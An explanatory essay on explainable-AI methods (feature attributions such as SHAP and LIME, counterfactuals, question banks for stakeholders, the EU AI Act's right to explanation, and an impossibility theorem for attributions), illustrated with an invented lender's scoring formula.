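# Whether explainability methods answer stakeholders' questions, and how to grade the evidence for their answers

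## What explainability methods produce and what people want from them

An explainability method is a procedure that produces information about how an AI model behaves or why it gave a particular output. An explainability tool is software that packages one or more of these methods. Demand for these methods comes from fields like finance, health care and criminal justice, where organisations use models that even their makers cannot interpret. A modern neural network can have millions of interconnected variables. Training sets their values, so nobody can find the reason for a decision by reading the code.

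A model's stakeholders, the people with a reason to question it, want different things. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (Liao and Varshney, 2022) lists developers who debug the model, business owners deciding whether to adopt it, decision-makers such as doctors who must judge when to rely on it, people whose lives its decisions affect, and regulators who audit it. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) asked 34 researchers and practitioners what they had wanted from explanations in a recent project. Of these, 58.8% wanted to understand patterns in data, the same share wanted to increase trust, 52.9% wanted to debug, and only 8.8% wanted to comply with regulations. These respondents use explainability methods in their work, and a person who has just been refused a loan by a model has other concerns. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter,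 Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) name three: to understand the decision, to contest it, and to find out what would change it.

### The main kinds of output

Some models, such as short decision trees and simple scoring formulas, need no separate explanation method because people can read them directly. For other models, developers apply a method after training, and most of these methods approximate the model in some way.

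The most widely used explanation is the feature attribution, which gives each input (or "feature"), such as income, a score for its share of responsibility for the model's output. Many attributions are additive. *The Explanation Game* (2019) defines an attribution as additive if a reference output plus the scores of all the inputs equals the output being explained. The reference is usually the model's average output or its output for a baseline input, such as an empty text.

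Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, compute their scores differently. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the input, runs the model on them, fits a simple linear formula to the results, and uses the formula's weights as the scores. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which starts with the output one would expect knowing nothing about the case. It then reveals the inputs one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected output. Because these changes can depend on the order in which inputs are revealed, SHAP averages over all possible orders. For images, software usually draws attributions as a saliency map, a picture with the influential regions highlighted.

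A counterfactual explanation is a change to the input that would have changed the model's output. Wachter and colleagues give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. Ideally the change is as small as possible, with everything else held constant, though they warn that the smallest change is not always the most helpful, since people can alter some facts about themselves more easily than others. The related individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve plots the model's output for one case as a single input varies.

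Other methods explain an output with examples. They might retrieve a past applicant who resembles this one and got the same result, or a nearly identical one who got the opposite result. Data attribution methods estimate which training examples influenced the output.

Attributions and counterfactuals relate a model's outputs to its inputs without examining the computation in between. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) contrasts LIME and SHAP, which describe how sensitive the output is to the inputs, with mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal computation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability also use the word "feature", but they mean a direction in the space of a network's internal activity that corresponds to a concept people can recognise. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph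 of the network that carries out a specific function. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces the field's history from early image networks, in which researchers found edge detectors in the first layers and more complex patterns further in, to sparse autoencoders. These are auxiliary networks that re-describe a model's activity as a combination of a few active features, and by mid-2024 researchers were running them on models with billions of parameters. Finding a concept inside a network does not show that the network uses it to produce the output in question.

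Finally, a language model can write an explanation of its own answer. This is the easiest kind of explanation to get, since the user only has to ask.

### An invented lender

A small example shows how two of these outputs can differ on the same decision. Suppose a lender scores applicants with this formula, with income and loan amount in thousands, and approves anyone who reaches 50:

Score = 50 + 0.5 × income − 10 × missed payments − loan amount

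An applicant with an income of 60, two missed payments and a request for 20 scores 50 + 30 − 20 − 20 = 40, and the lender refuses. The attribution compares this applicant with a reference applicant who has an income of 80, one missed payment and the same request, and who scores 50 + 40 − 10 − 20 = 60. In a linear formula like this one, with independent inputs, an input's SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, as Lundberg and Lee note. Here the reference applicant's values are used in place of the averages.

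| Input | Applicant | Reference | Weight | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 60 | 80 | 0.5 | −10 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 1 | −10 | −10 |
| Loan amount (thousands) | 20 | 20 | −1 | 0 |
| Score | 40 | 60 | | −20 |

The attributions add up to −20, exactly the gap between the two scores. Income and missed payments have equal attributions, and the loan amount has an attribution of zero.

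The applicant is 10 points short, and any of three counterfactual changes would close the gap: an income of 80, one fewer missed payment, or a request for 10 thousand instead of 20 (50 + 30 − 20 − 10 = 50). The applicant cannot bring about either of the first two by tomorrow, so the most practical route to approval is to request less, even though the amount requested is the one input with an attribution of zero.

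Both outputs are correct. The loan amount's attribution of zero means only that the applicant and the reference applicant asked for the same amount. If the reference applicant had asked for 10 thousand, the attribution would have been −10, even though the lender's formula and the applicant were the same. The outputs answer the two questions that a refused mortgage applicant asks in *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020): why was the loan denied, and what could the applicant do differently to get it next time?

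The divergence does not depend on a convenient choice of reference. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) compares two decision systems with identical SHAP scores, 0.5 for each of two inputs. One system has two counterfactual explanations, and the other has only one, which involves both inputs. The attributions make the two decisions look essentially the same, but a person trying to reverse them would need to act differently in each case. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result for a class of attribution methods that includes SHAP. For moderately rich models, such as neural networks of reasonable size, a user who relies on these attributions cannot in general do better than random guessing about whether raising an input would raise the output. An attribution of zero does not show that the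 output is insensitive to that input. The theorem does not cover linear formulas like the lender's, where the zero has the simpler cause already given.

Both of the lender's outputs are local explanations because they explain a single decision. A global explanation describes the model as a whole. The lender's formula is itself a global explanation, since it shows that each extra thousand of income adds half a point for every applicant. When a model is opaque, people often train a simple model to imitate it and read the simple model instead. Liao and Varshney describe this as an approximate overview, which may leave out corner cases.

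People easily mistake local explanations for global ones. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) showed nine people without training in machine learning an ICE curve for one credit applicant, and all nine assumed that the trend would hold for other applicants. They would have been right about the invented lender, but the model in the interviews was a neural network, and nothing in one applicant's curve justified the assumption.

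### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose the lender writes to the refused applicant that their employment history is too short. The explanation sounds reasonable but is false, because the formula doesn't use employment history. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. A printout of every number in a neural network would be perfectly faithful but not plausible, since hardly any defendant could make sense of it.

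Faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation simpler than the model loses some information, so a determined critic will nearly always find an input where the explanation doesn't match the model. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input, rather than ask whether it is faithful.

The distinction between plausibility and faithfulness matters most today for language models' explanations of their own outputs, because fluent text is plausible almost by default. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that developers train these models in ways that favour plausibility at the expense of faithfulness. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that the models are unlikely to be genuinely introspecting, and that asking for an explanation may change the prediction.

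Recent experiments are more favourable to self-explanations than these arguments would suggest. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models tried to predict a language model's behaviour with and without its explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best-performing models they corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether edits that models said would change their own predictions actually did. Larger models did better, by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found a less consistent relation with size, with no clear trend among proprietary models. Both results concern behaviour, and a self-explanation can help someone predict what a model will do without being a record of how the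 model did it.

### Three checks

All this suggests three checks on any explanation, in an order that saves work:

1. Is it an answer to the question that the person asked?
2. Is it true of the model?
3. Does it help the person who asked?

It makes sense to begin with the question, because an output has to be read as a claim before anyone can test whether it is true. In *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, Vlases and Morrison (2026) formally define a person's uncertainty as an input, an output and a particular gap in understanding. Only some of the available methods can close that gap, and an explanation from any other method leaves the person as uncertain as before. Two people can ask the same question about the same output and need different methods, because one wants to reverse the decision and the other wants to learn about the domain. Vlases and Morrison argue from premises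 and ran no experiment.

Xuan and colleagues found that these mismatches were common and that the people who made them mostly did not notice. Seven of their nine interviewees took the inputs named in a counterfactual to be the most important ones in the original decision. The lender's applicant, reading the counterfactual this way, would conclude that the loan amount was the main reason for the rejection. In a follow-up with 316 participants, those who saw only an attribution and a short note on what it meant identified just 28.7% of the questions that the attribution could not answer. Designers who want to avoid such mismatches can start from a question bank, an organised list of the questions that stakeholders ask or are likely to ask.

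An answer is faithful if it is true of the model. The lender's letter about employment history is not faithful, but the advice to ask for 10 thousand is, and anyone able to rerun the formula could confirm it. That advice also answers the applicant's question, but it is no use if the applicant needs the full 20 thousand to repair a roof. Moshkovitz and colleagues similarly argue that most uses of explanations require faithfulness, but that a faithful explanation can still be too coarse to give anyone insight.

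An explanation can also help users without being true. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the nicer-looking explanations, so they follow the model more often when it is correct and make better decisions. The highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its output, but someone who measured only the users' performance would call it a success.

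Jessica Hullman argues in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* that anyone proposing an explanation method should specify a decision that it improves, such as a refused applicant's choice of whether to put effort into changing part of the application. By this standard, a perfectly rational decision-maker who already had the inputs and knew how they relate to outcomes would gain nothing from explanations such as attribution scores, because these only rework information that the inputs already contain. Such explanations can be valuable only because real people do not extract all the useful information from the raw inputs, and experiments are needed to measure how much they gain.

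### Tests with and without people

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) divides experiments for evaluating interpretability into three types, according to who takes part and how realistic the task is.

Functionally-grounded tests involve no people. The researcher measures a formal stand-in for the quality of an explanation, such as how few inputs it includes. These tests cost little to run, and Doshi-Velez and Kim consider them most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the stand-in reflects explanation quality.

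Human-grounded tests give people a simplified task. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, or say what would have to change for the output to be different. Lay volunteers can do these tasks, so researchers can recruit many at modest cost.

Application-grounded tests observe real users doing real tasks, such as doctors making diagnoses. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the method's output with explanations written by people, which is a demanding baseline. Such tests are slow and expensive, and machine-learning papers rarely include any user studies.

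This division does not exactly match the three checks. When participants in an experiment pick the explanation they prefer, their choice measures plausibility rather than truth, as Jacovi and Goldberg insist. Asking them to predict the model's output is a stricter test, because their predictions can be wrong. That possibility separates a supported answer, which is backed by a reported test it could have failed, from an unsupported one, which has only been asserted or shown on chosen examples.

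Evidence for an answer supports only the claim that the researchers tested. Doshi-Velez and Kim write that "the claim of the research should match the type of the evaluation". If volunteers who see the lender's attributions can predict the scores of new applicants, the lender has evidence that people can learn the formula from the attributions. To claim that the attributions help refused applicants get loans, the lender would have to give them to refused applicants and compare how many later got loans with how many did in a similar group that received only the refusal.

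## Finding out which questions stakeholders ask

With a question bank, a design team doesn't have to guess what people will want to know about a system. Researchers can build one by listening to users or by working back from what the available methods can answer. The best-known bank started from the methods. Researchers later compared it with what users said at work and found gaps.

### The XAI Question Bank

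Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, studied how designers at IBM put explainable AI (XAI) into products. To have something concrete to show the designers, they listed questions that existing algorithms could address. They matched each method in a published classification of explanation methods to the types of question it could answer, borrowing the types from earlier research on software that adapts to its user's situation. Four of those types carried over directly: how the system works, why it gave an output, why it did not give another, and what it would do with a different input. The matching led them to add two types, one for methods that find changes that would alter an output and one for methods that find changes that would leave it the same. They then added three categories of descriptive information, for a total of nine.

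The questions in the right-hand column below are invented to fit the lender of the previous section.

| Category | What it asks about | A question for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The training data | Whose past loans did you learn from? |
| Output | What the system produces and how to use it | What does a score of 40 mean? |
| Performance | Accuracy and limits | How often do you refuse people who would have repaid? |
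| How | The overall logic | How do you score applicants? |
| Why | The reason for one output | Why did you refuse me? |
| Why not | The absence of another output | Why didn't you approve me, when you approved my colleague? |
| What if | The output for a changed input | What would I score if I asked for 15 thousand? |
| How to be that | Changes that would alter the output | What would get me approved? |
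| How to still be this | Changes that would not alter it | You approved me, but how far could my income fall before you would refuse? |

The researchers interviewed 20 design and user-experience practitioners, nearly all working on different products. Each practitioner listed the questions that users of one product asked, then went through the categories on cards and said which ones users raised.

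The transcripts contained 170 user questions, and the nine categories covered 124 of them, or 73%. Of the other 46, the researchers set aside 22 as specific to a product, such as a request for an article summary. They sorted the remaining 24 into five new types of question under the heading "Others", including questions about how the system changes over time, what a technical term means, and why the system uses a particular input at all.

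The 73% overstates how many of the questions the original list anticipated. For example, a question about the size of the training sample counted as covered because it belongs under Input, although the original list had no such question. Only one researcher did the coding, and the interviewees may have thought of some of the 170 questions only after seeing the cards. The figure shows that the categories are broad enough to sort most questions, but it doesn't measure whether any tool can answer them.

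The designers interviewed often ranked questions about particular outputs at the top. Users of every product asked these questions, usually after an output surprised them. People who ask why something happened often want to know why what they expected did not happen, and the methods answered that question poorly. One designer complained that LIME could give a garment's boot cut as the reason it would not sell, without showing whether a skinny cut would have sold any better. The designers repeatedly ranked questions about performance at the bottom, partly because they doubted that lay users could do much with an accuracy figure.

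Questions about changed inputs also ranked low. Three of the nine categories concern them, yet the designers recalled only three such questions from users. These categories may be on the list only because algorithms exist to answer the questions in them. But users may also not think to ask for something that no product has offered them, and once the designers saw the cards, they readily thought of uses, such as letting supply-chain managers try out different scenarios. The low ranking may also reflect the sample, since these products mostly helped people with their work. "What would get me approved?" is an obvious question for someone the lender has just refused.

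### What users asked at work

By May 2023 the bank had 434 citations on Google Scholar, but hardly anyone had checked it against users. Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues did so in *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023), recording 12 art historians as they used imgs.ai, a visual search tool for museum collections. Each participant spent about 25 minutes on an image search from their own research, thinking aloud. The researchers did not prompt them to say what they wanted explained, so the questions arose during the search.

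Three of the researchers then coded the transcripts independently, using the bank's 49 questions as labels and marking anything that fitted none of them. They discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus, and dropped any new question that made sense only for this tool. Eleven were left:

- Two concerned the interface: what the system can do, and what a particular button or control does. These needed a new category.
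- Two concerned settings that the user can change, and how they affect the results.
- Four concerned the output: where a result comes from, what range of material the results cover, how many there can be, and why the system shows particular items before the user has done anything.
- Three concerned the system's history and makers: how updates have changed it, whether it learns from this user's actions, and who is responsible for it.

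Most of these questions call for documentation, a clearer screen or somebody's name, and no attribution or counterfactual would answer them, which is probably why a list built from algorithms lacked them. Sipos and colleagues report that the question bank's makers knew of usability guidelines for AI but left usability needs out because the guidelines gave no methods for meeting them. Sipos and colleagues object that a need is still a need even if nobody can meet it. The objection is sound for a bank that is supposed to record what people ask, but it makes it harder to decide which questions belong there, since people wonder what a button does in any software.

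The coders also had trouble telling some of the bank's existing questions apart. They often attached both "How does the system make predictions?" and "What is the system's overall logic?" to the same remark, and spent a long time working out the difference. They wrote a definition and an example for every question, old and new, and recommend that each team agree on its own definitions before using the bank. Their evidence comes from one profession using one search tool, and they had not yet tried the definitions on anyone outside the team.

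### People with several roles

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, found that people do not divide neatly by role, although a common plan is to sort their questions that way, with one list for developers, another for regulators and so on. The researchers interviewed 18 professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems, many of them in military or intelligence work. All but two had experience in more than one role, and people in different roles often wanted the same things explained in the same way.

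Only about half of the interviewees said that they always wanted explanations or needed better ones, though the researchers had expected all of them to. Four saw no need for themselves or others to go into the technical details. The interviewees also spoke of other people's need for explanations more often than their own, which is a reason to be careful with any list of questions that comes from people speaking on behalf of users.

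They often wanted something other than an account of the model. More than half asked about the data or wanted to see how the system handled further scenarios. They wanted to know how it fails, to try it out, and to talk to an engineer they trusted. The "playbook" that Hoffman and colleagues compiled for nine roles therefore lists people to consult as well as things to explain. A trainer, for example, needs a rich collection of borderline cases, and a lawyer needs an analysis of the system's biases and assumptions.

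Most of the interviewees' comments were about how a system works in general, while the IBM designers prioritized questions about particular outputs. The difference probably comes from who was speaking, since people who buy or evaluate a system need to know how it behaves overall, while someone who has just seen a strange result wants to know the reason for it.

All 18 of Hoffman's interviewees had postgraduate degrees, and 16 were men. Nobody in the three studies was interviewed as the subject of a decision like the lender's.

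### Questions set by law

Legislators have already written some of the questions for people in that position. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act (text as amended in July 2026, from the European Commission's *Article 86* page) gives them the right to demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer, the organisation that used the system. The explanations must cover the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

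The right applies only to decisions based on the output of a system that Annex III of the Act lists as high-risk, such as one that assesses people's creditworthiness. It does not cover the critical infrastructure systems on that list. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, which the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. EU or national law can make exceptions, and Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

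A request for the main elements of a decision is close to a Why question. Explaining the system's role, however, requires information about the lender's procedures, namely whether an employee looked at the score and whether that employee could overrule it. No method that examines only the model can supply this information. Article 86 also does not expressly require the lender to say what the applicant could change. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), insists that the explanation must let consumers challenge decisions effectively. By that standard, a letter that named income as a main element but omitted the income figure the lender used would fall short, because the applicant could not tell whether the figure was wrong.

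The date from which people can use this right is less clear than it should be. Formally, the right has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) in the Official Journal of the European Union, postponed the main rules on Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. But it postponed only parts of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) also shows the general date as unchanged, except for provisions with their own dates.

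The right to an explanation under Article 86 may not yet help many people in practice. The EU has postponed several rules, including those that classify a system as high-risk. The amended Article 111(2) also exempts operators of high-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules take effect, unless the design of those systems changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If a private lender uses an existing AI system to turn somebody down in December 2026, that person may therefore have trouble relying on Article 86. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives December 2027 for the Annex III rules and no separate date for the right to an explanation. Businesses can already find guidance on answering requests for explanations, for instance in the Austrian Ministry of Social Affairs'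 *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025).

### Collecting the questions

A team can start with a question bank or a statute, but it still has to find out what its own stakeholders ask. The research supports a five-step procedure for this.

1. Name the person and the decision at stake. Vermeire, Laugel and colleagues (2021), in *How to choose an Explainability Method?*, offer a card for this, with a questionnaire to fill it in. It records the business process and the system, the person's role and background, what they want to learn, and any constraints such as privacy. The decision matters because it determines which reasons are useful. One of the IBM designers worked on a tool that predicts late deliveries. If the cause is the weather, nobody can do anything about it, but a quick phone call may fix a smaller problem.

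2. Collect questions in the person's own words, before showing them any list. Asking people directly what they want explained gives distorted results, as Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *From Quality Properties to Practice*, note in their review of earlier research. The situation is hypothetical, and people tend to accept an explanation when somebody offers one because they see no drawback. Watching people work, as in the study of art historians, avoids much of this. Where a team has to ask, an earlier industrial case study by Obaidi's group found that interviews produced the most distinct needs for the time spent, while surveys produced the most needs overall but with more repetition. Showing participants a list after they had spoken freely brought out further needs, and more varied ones.

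3. Separate questions about the model from questions about data, performance or responsibility. "Why did you refuse me?" is about the lender's model. "Where did you get my income figure?" is about data, "How often are you wrong?" is about performance, and "Who can overturn this?" is about responsibility. Only questions about the model need an explainability method, and choosing one is a task of its own. The others need records, test results or a person to contact.

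4. Rank the questions by what the person will do with the answers. Liao and colleagues had interviewees sort the cards by priority where time allowed, and suggest doing the same with users. The order depends on the setting. Accuracy ranked low overall, but one designer pointed out that doctors care a great deal about which kind of mistake a system makes, because they would much rather see false alarms than miss a tumour. A team should also accept that some people want no explanation.

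5. Write down what would count as an answer, in terms that a test could show to be unmet. "The letter should explain the refusal clearly" will not do, because almost any letter could pass. A usable version would be: "When the lender refuses an application, the letter states the largest loan that the formula would have approved for the same applicant on that day." For the applicant in the example that is 10 thousand, and anyone with the formula can check it.

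The last step has received the least attention, and Obaidi and colleagues set out to improve it. They gathered candidate properties of a good requirement from published research and three interviews with developers, then had 20 practitioners rate them. The resulting guideline has ten properties. For example, a requirement should have only one possible interpretation, deal with one thing and include a way to verify it. The writer should state who acts, what triggers the action, what the system does and what outcome to expect, and avoid words such as "intuitive".

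The practitioners also ranked correctness near the top, but the researchers left it out of the guideline because nobody can judge it from the text alone. A precise, testable requirement can still miss what the person wanted to know. The lender's letter about the largest available loan would not help an applicant who only wanted to know whether the lender had counted a missed payment by mistake. So the people whose questions the written requirement is supposed to answer have to check it.

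The researchers then built the guideline into a tool that uses a language model to draft and check requirements. Six practitioners each wrote three requirements by hand and then three with the tool. The average time fell from 1 minute 51 seconds to 1 minute 25 seconds, though practice may explain part of the drop. Eighteen developers who compared the results found no significant difference in quality. The practitioners had the guideline in both conditions, so the experiment cannot show whether the guideline itself improves requirements. Some requirements written with the tool were still weak. One called for explanations that would make a mathematics app easier to understand, without specifying which parts were confusing or how anyone could check that the explanations had worked.

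One of the tool's options is to change the system so that the question no longer arises. For example, if art historians keep wondering what a button does, a better label helps them more than an explanation.

### Who should write the list

A list of questions that researchers derive from existing methods tends to overstate how many of stakeholders' questions those methods answer. Suppose a tool is said to answer 30 of the original 49 questions, a coverage of 61%. If it can answer none of the art historians' eleven questions, adding them lowers its coverage to 50%. A list built this way is also most likely to omit questions that no algorithm can answer, which include much of what people ask about data and responsibility.

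Relying on designers as proxies for users adds another bias. Designers remember the questions that reached them, and users who gave up on a product may never have sent any. The designers in the original study also all worked for one company. Liao and colleagues acknowledge both limits, call the question bank a starting point, and propose that others extend it by asking end users directly. They built the bank to prompt discussion in interviews and deliberately based it on existing methods. These limits become a problem when somebody uses the bank to measure what people need.

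There is still a good case for a shared list, because readers can compare two tools only if both have been scored on the same questions, such as the original 49 or the 112 in a later bank. If each team wrote its own list, it could leave out whatever its tool handles badly without outsiders noticing. A fixed list also makes its own omissions easier to find. Sipos and colleagues could identify eleven missing questions because they had the 49 for comparison. The interviews by Hoffman and colleagues have no such reference point, so it is hard to tell how much their findings differ from those at IBM.

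Teams can get most of both benefits by collecting stakeholders' questions freely before comparing them with the shared question bank. They can then report how many of the bank's questions the tool answers and how many of their own stakeholders' questions it answers. Questions that no method can answer should stay in both totals. Reporting both figures would make it easy to spot a tool that does well on the bank but badly with its own users.

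## Checking that the output answers the question asked

A correctly computed explanation can still fail to answer the person's question. Statistics has long had the same problem. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no effect, but many people read it as the probability that there is no effect. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, argue that explanations are statistics too. Each one summarizes a complicated model in a few numbers, which can answer only some questions.

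Every explainability method should have a clear link between what it computes and a question that people ask. Counterfactual explanations have this link because they state what would need to change for the output to be different. Feature attributions mostly lack it. They are supposed to show which inputs were important, but different attribution methods often give very different scores for the same output, so they cannot all be measuring the same kind of importance.

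### Matching questions to methods

*Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) is the most direct attempt to pair questions with methods. For each category of question in the XAI Question Bank, its guide lists the kinds of explanation that could answer such questions and some methods that produce them. Six of the categories cover questions about the model's behaviour.

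| Question | Form of the answer | Methods in the guide |
|---|---|---|
| Why? | The inputs that mattered most, a rule that the case satisfies, or similar cases with the same output | SHAP, LIME, anchors, retrieval of examples |
| Why not? | The changes needed for the other output, the inputs that guarantee this one, or typical cases with the other output | Contrastive explanations, counterfactuals, retrieval of examples |
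| What if? | The output for the changed input | Interactive what-if tools, partial dependence plots |
| How to be that? | Changes that would alter the output, or a nearly identical case with a different one | Counterfactuals, contrastive explanations |
| How to still be this? | Ranges or rules that guarantee the same output, or different cases that share it | Anchors, contrastive explanations |
| How does it work overall? | Rules, a decision tree, or the general effect of each input | Rule lists, simple imitation models, global importance scores, partial dependence plots |

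The three forms of answer to "Why?" give different information. For the invented lender's refused applicant, an attribution divides the shortfall from the reference applicant among the applicant's figures. An anchor is a rule for which all or most matching cases get the same output. For example, the lender refuses everyone with an income of 60 thousand or less, two or more missed payments, and a request above 10 thousand. A similar applicant whom the lender also refused would show that the lender is consistent, but not which figures mattered.

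"Why not?" always involves a comparison, and the answer has to use the one the person has in mind. Suppose the applicant's colleague has the same income, asked for the same amount and was approved with one missed payment. The applicant's extra missed payment then fully explains the different outcomes. The usual attribution gives income as much weight as missed payments, which makes no sense to an applicant whose colleague earns no more. If the lender recomputes the attribution with the colleague as the reference, income gets zero and missed payments get all of the ten-point gap.

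The lender can answer "What if?" by rerunning the formula. A request for 15 thousand would score 45 and still be refused. Partial dependence plots are weaker here because they show the average output over many cases as one input varies. In the lender's formula, everybody's score moves with the average, but in a model whose inputs interact, one person's score can move in the opposite direction.

An answer to "How to be that?" must give the input to change, the direction and the amount. For "How to still be this?", the answer should be a range of input values that keep the outcome the same. For example, the lender approved the reference applicant on an income of 80 thousand, and would still approve the loan if that income fell to 60 thousand and nothing else changed. An anchor can give such a range, but it guarantees the outcome only if its rule has no exceptions.

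The lender can answer "How does it work overall?" by showing its formula. If a model is opaque, a simple model that imitates it gives only an approximate answer.

Liao and colleagues built the guide from surveys of the technical literature and revised it after comments from five data scientists and explainability researchers. They limited it mostly to methods in existing software and call it a suggestion. They did not test whether the output listed for each question enables people to answer it, so the guide is a reasonable place to start looking for a method, but it is not evidence that the method works.

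The wording of a question may also not reliably show its category. Liao and colleagues tried their process on a hospital system that predicts patients' risk of events such as unplanned hospitalisation, and collected 54 questions from nine doctors and research nurses. One participant asked why a patient was at risk, which the researchers filed under "Why?". She added that she wanted the reason "in a way that I can either address, or acknowledge". If the main reason were the patient's age, an attribution would answer her question as worded but give her nothing to address. The process therefore has interviewers also ask why the person wants to know and what a good answer would look like.

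The guide has no row for someone who thinks the decision was wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes contesting a decision from reversing it by changing one's circumstances, and argues that counterfactuals, LIME and anchors are of limited value for contesting. In one of its examples, a lender rejects an applicant for living in a neighbourhood with many loan defaults. A counterfactual might show that moving house would change the decision, but the applicant needs grounds for objecting to the use of the neighbourhood at all.

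### Why an attribution of zero misleads

The loan amount has an attribution of zero because the method compares the applicant with a reference applicant who wants the same amount. But the applicant is asking for a comparison between their application and the same application with one figure changed.

A second lender shows how much the attribution leaves out. This one ignores the loan amount altogether:

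Score = 30 + 0.5 × income − 10 × missed payments

The second lender gives the applicant 40 and the reference applicant 60, as the first does, and its attributions are also the same: −10 for income, −10 for missed payments and zero for the loan amount. Asking for 10 thousand less would get the applicant approved by the first lender but make no difference at the second. Someone who sees only the scores and attributions cannot tell which lender they are dealing with.

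Chen and Storchan (2021), in *Seven challenges for harmonizing explainability requirements*, describe the same gap in terms of grammar. Methods like SHAP and LIME provide evidence for sentences such as "if the applicant doesn't have enough income, she won't get the loan", while counterfactual methods provide it for sentences such as "if she increased her income, she would get the loan". The first can be true when the second is false, for instance if the lender would reject her for missed payments whatever her income.

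Even specialists often misread scores of zero. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' outcomes. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, who are themselves critics of attributions, write in *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) that an input with a score of zero can change freely without changing the prediction. The first lender's loan amount is a counterexample.

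Cheon and colleagues' main contribution is measuring how often high scores mislead. US lenders must give people the principal reasons for refusing them credit, and many pick those reasons by listing the inputs with the highest SHAP or LIME scores. The researchers trained models on three public lending datasets and generated a letter for each refused person, naming up to four inputs. They then checked whether changing any one of the named inputs, within what is physically and logically possible, could reverse the refusal. For logistic regression, a standard and fairly simple model, they found the following shares of refused applicants.

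| Dataset | Some single input could reverse the refusal | SHAP letter names such an input | LIME letter names such an input |
|---|---|---|---|
| heloc | 41.0% | 22.7% | 7.3% |
| german | 74.2% | 0.0% | 8.3% |
| givemecredit | 72.4% | 53.2% | 34.5% |

The first column is needed to interpret these results fairly. On the heloc data, 77.3% of the SHAP letters named no input that could reverse the refusal by itself, but for 59% of the people no such input existed. Some of them would have needed to change several inputs at once, and for 22.2% no change would have led to approval. The letters still listed reasons for these people, as if there were something to fix. Leaving out inputs that nobody can change, such as age, raised the share of SHAP letters on heloc that named an input able to reverse the refusal by itself only from 22.7% to 29.7%.

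Cheon and colleagues propose a score: the share of possible changes to an input that would reverse the refusal. It finds a workable input whenever one exists, but only because it tries the changes on the model. Their checks ruled out only plainly impossible changes, so a particular person may be unable to change some of the "workable" inputs.

Naming the right input is not always enough either. A more complex model rejected an applicant who was using 99% of their available credit. It would have approved them at 66%, but not at 55%. For another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, the only change in income that would have helped was a cut of at least 581. A letter that gave only "income" as the reason would lead this applicant to try to earn more, which would not help.

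One fix is to base the attribution on the change. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) divides up the difference in output between a case and its counterfactual, whereas ordinary SHAP compares the case with a background population. *Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations* (You, Bian and Cao, 2024) uses attributions to decide which changes in a counterfactual a person can skip. Across four datasets and twelve models, its method reached the same results with 26–45% of the original changes. Both approaches need an existing counterfactual to start from.

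### The impossibility theorem

The two lenders may look like a contrived pair, but Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such pairs exist for any case and any input once models are moderately complex. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

- Completeness means that the attribution is additive, with the average output over a set of reference cases (the baseline) as its reference output.
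- Linearity applies when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input. Each input must then get the score that it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients is a popular method for neural networks that adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a straight path from the baseline to the case.

The theorem also assumes that the input can vary around its current value and that at least part of the baseline lies outside that range. The family of possible models must be rich enough to combine the local behaviour in question with straight-line pieces elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks are.

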